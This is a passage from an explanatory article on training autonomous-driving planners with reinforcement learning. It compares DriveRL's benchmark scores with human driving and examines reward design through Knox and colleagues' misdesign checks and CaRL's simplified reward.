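where each q scores one aspect of driving quality between 0 and 1, such as comfort, speeding or time to collision. In a weighted sum, smooth driving can make up for a dangerous gap. In a product, a score of zero for the gap cancels the other five.

The simulator also creates events that are rare in recordings. About 3 per cent of the cars that start directly ahead brake suddenly during a simulated drive, at up to 10 m/s². The developers could set this rate, which is impossible with a fixed archive of recordings.

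DriveRL averaged 93.01 out of 100 on nuPlan's measure of progress, safety, compliance with traffic rules and comfort. A version that also tries out 64 possible actions before each move averaged 93.57 across three sets of scenes, each tested both with surrounding cars that follow their recorded paths and with cars that react. When the cars follow their recorded paths, this version averages 94.2 and a replay of the human driver averages 91.2. The replay does much worse when the cars react, but it can't adapt when they depart from the recording.

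A planner can outscore human driving on this measure without driving in a way that people would prefer or expect. DriveRL also received the exact positions of surrounding road users. A separate, camera-only planner learned from DriveRL's trajectories, and the developers used another benchmark, NAVSIM, to compare training data for that planner.

| Training trajectories | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Human | 93.92 |
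| DriveRL | 93.61 |
| DriveRL, with additional goals | 94.41 |

DriveRL's trajectories were slightly less useful than human ones until the developers had it drive to different goals in the same scene, which added alternatives that a recording of where the human went can't show. Human driving still had some influence, because the training scenes came from recordings and DriveRL's own training used positions the human driver later reached as goals.

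DriveRL's published vehicle model has no tyre slip, so the nuPlan results don't measure performance on ice. Engineers could add slippery roads to the simulator and keep the penalty for collisions. They would also need a realistic model of how other people drive on ice.

### How good are hand-written rewards?

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 rewarded the car for good outcomes and also for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the lane centre. A reward for staying near the centre can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may fail in conditions the team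 didn't test.

Knox and colleagues also propose checking whether a reward function scores a car that stays parked higher than one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate this, seven scored the crash higher.

Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving remained the better choice at up to 4,666 times the crash rate per kilometre that they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. They acknowledge the counterargument that a heavy crash penalty can stop a learner from moving at all, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves.

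Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, address flawed rewards by simplifying them. Their reward is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for offences such as speeding, and a collision ends the drive. They found that an older, more detailed reward had taught cars to wait at green lights, because it rewarded them for standing still at red ones. With 256 simulated steps per training update, the detailed reward led to a driving score of 34 and the simple reward to 21. With 1,024 steps per update, the scores were 2 and 38. The simple reward therefore allowed more practice, and its score rose to 64 with 300 million steps.

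A simple reward can still fail Knox and colleagues' checks. The totals below use the published formulas, with no discounting and the maximum score for driving quality.

| Reward | Stay parked | Crash halfway | Arrive safely | Crash rate at which driving and parking score equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 0 | 49 | 100 | None: driving always scores higher |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 0 | −1 | 1 | 50% of trips |
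| DriveRL | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 25% of trips |

These figures do not mean the trained cars crash this often. Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward so that a car scores highest by completing the route without an offence. When a policy can find such a drive, the size of the collision penalty hardly affects what it does. This is a good reply to Knox and colleagues for ordinary roads, and the low collision rates of recent systems support it.

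The reply is weaker on ice or in fog, where even the best driving may carry some risk and the size of the collision penalty can determine whether the car sets off at all. Practice in simulation only optimises the driving for whatever penalty the engineer chose.
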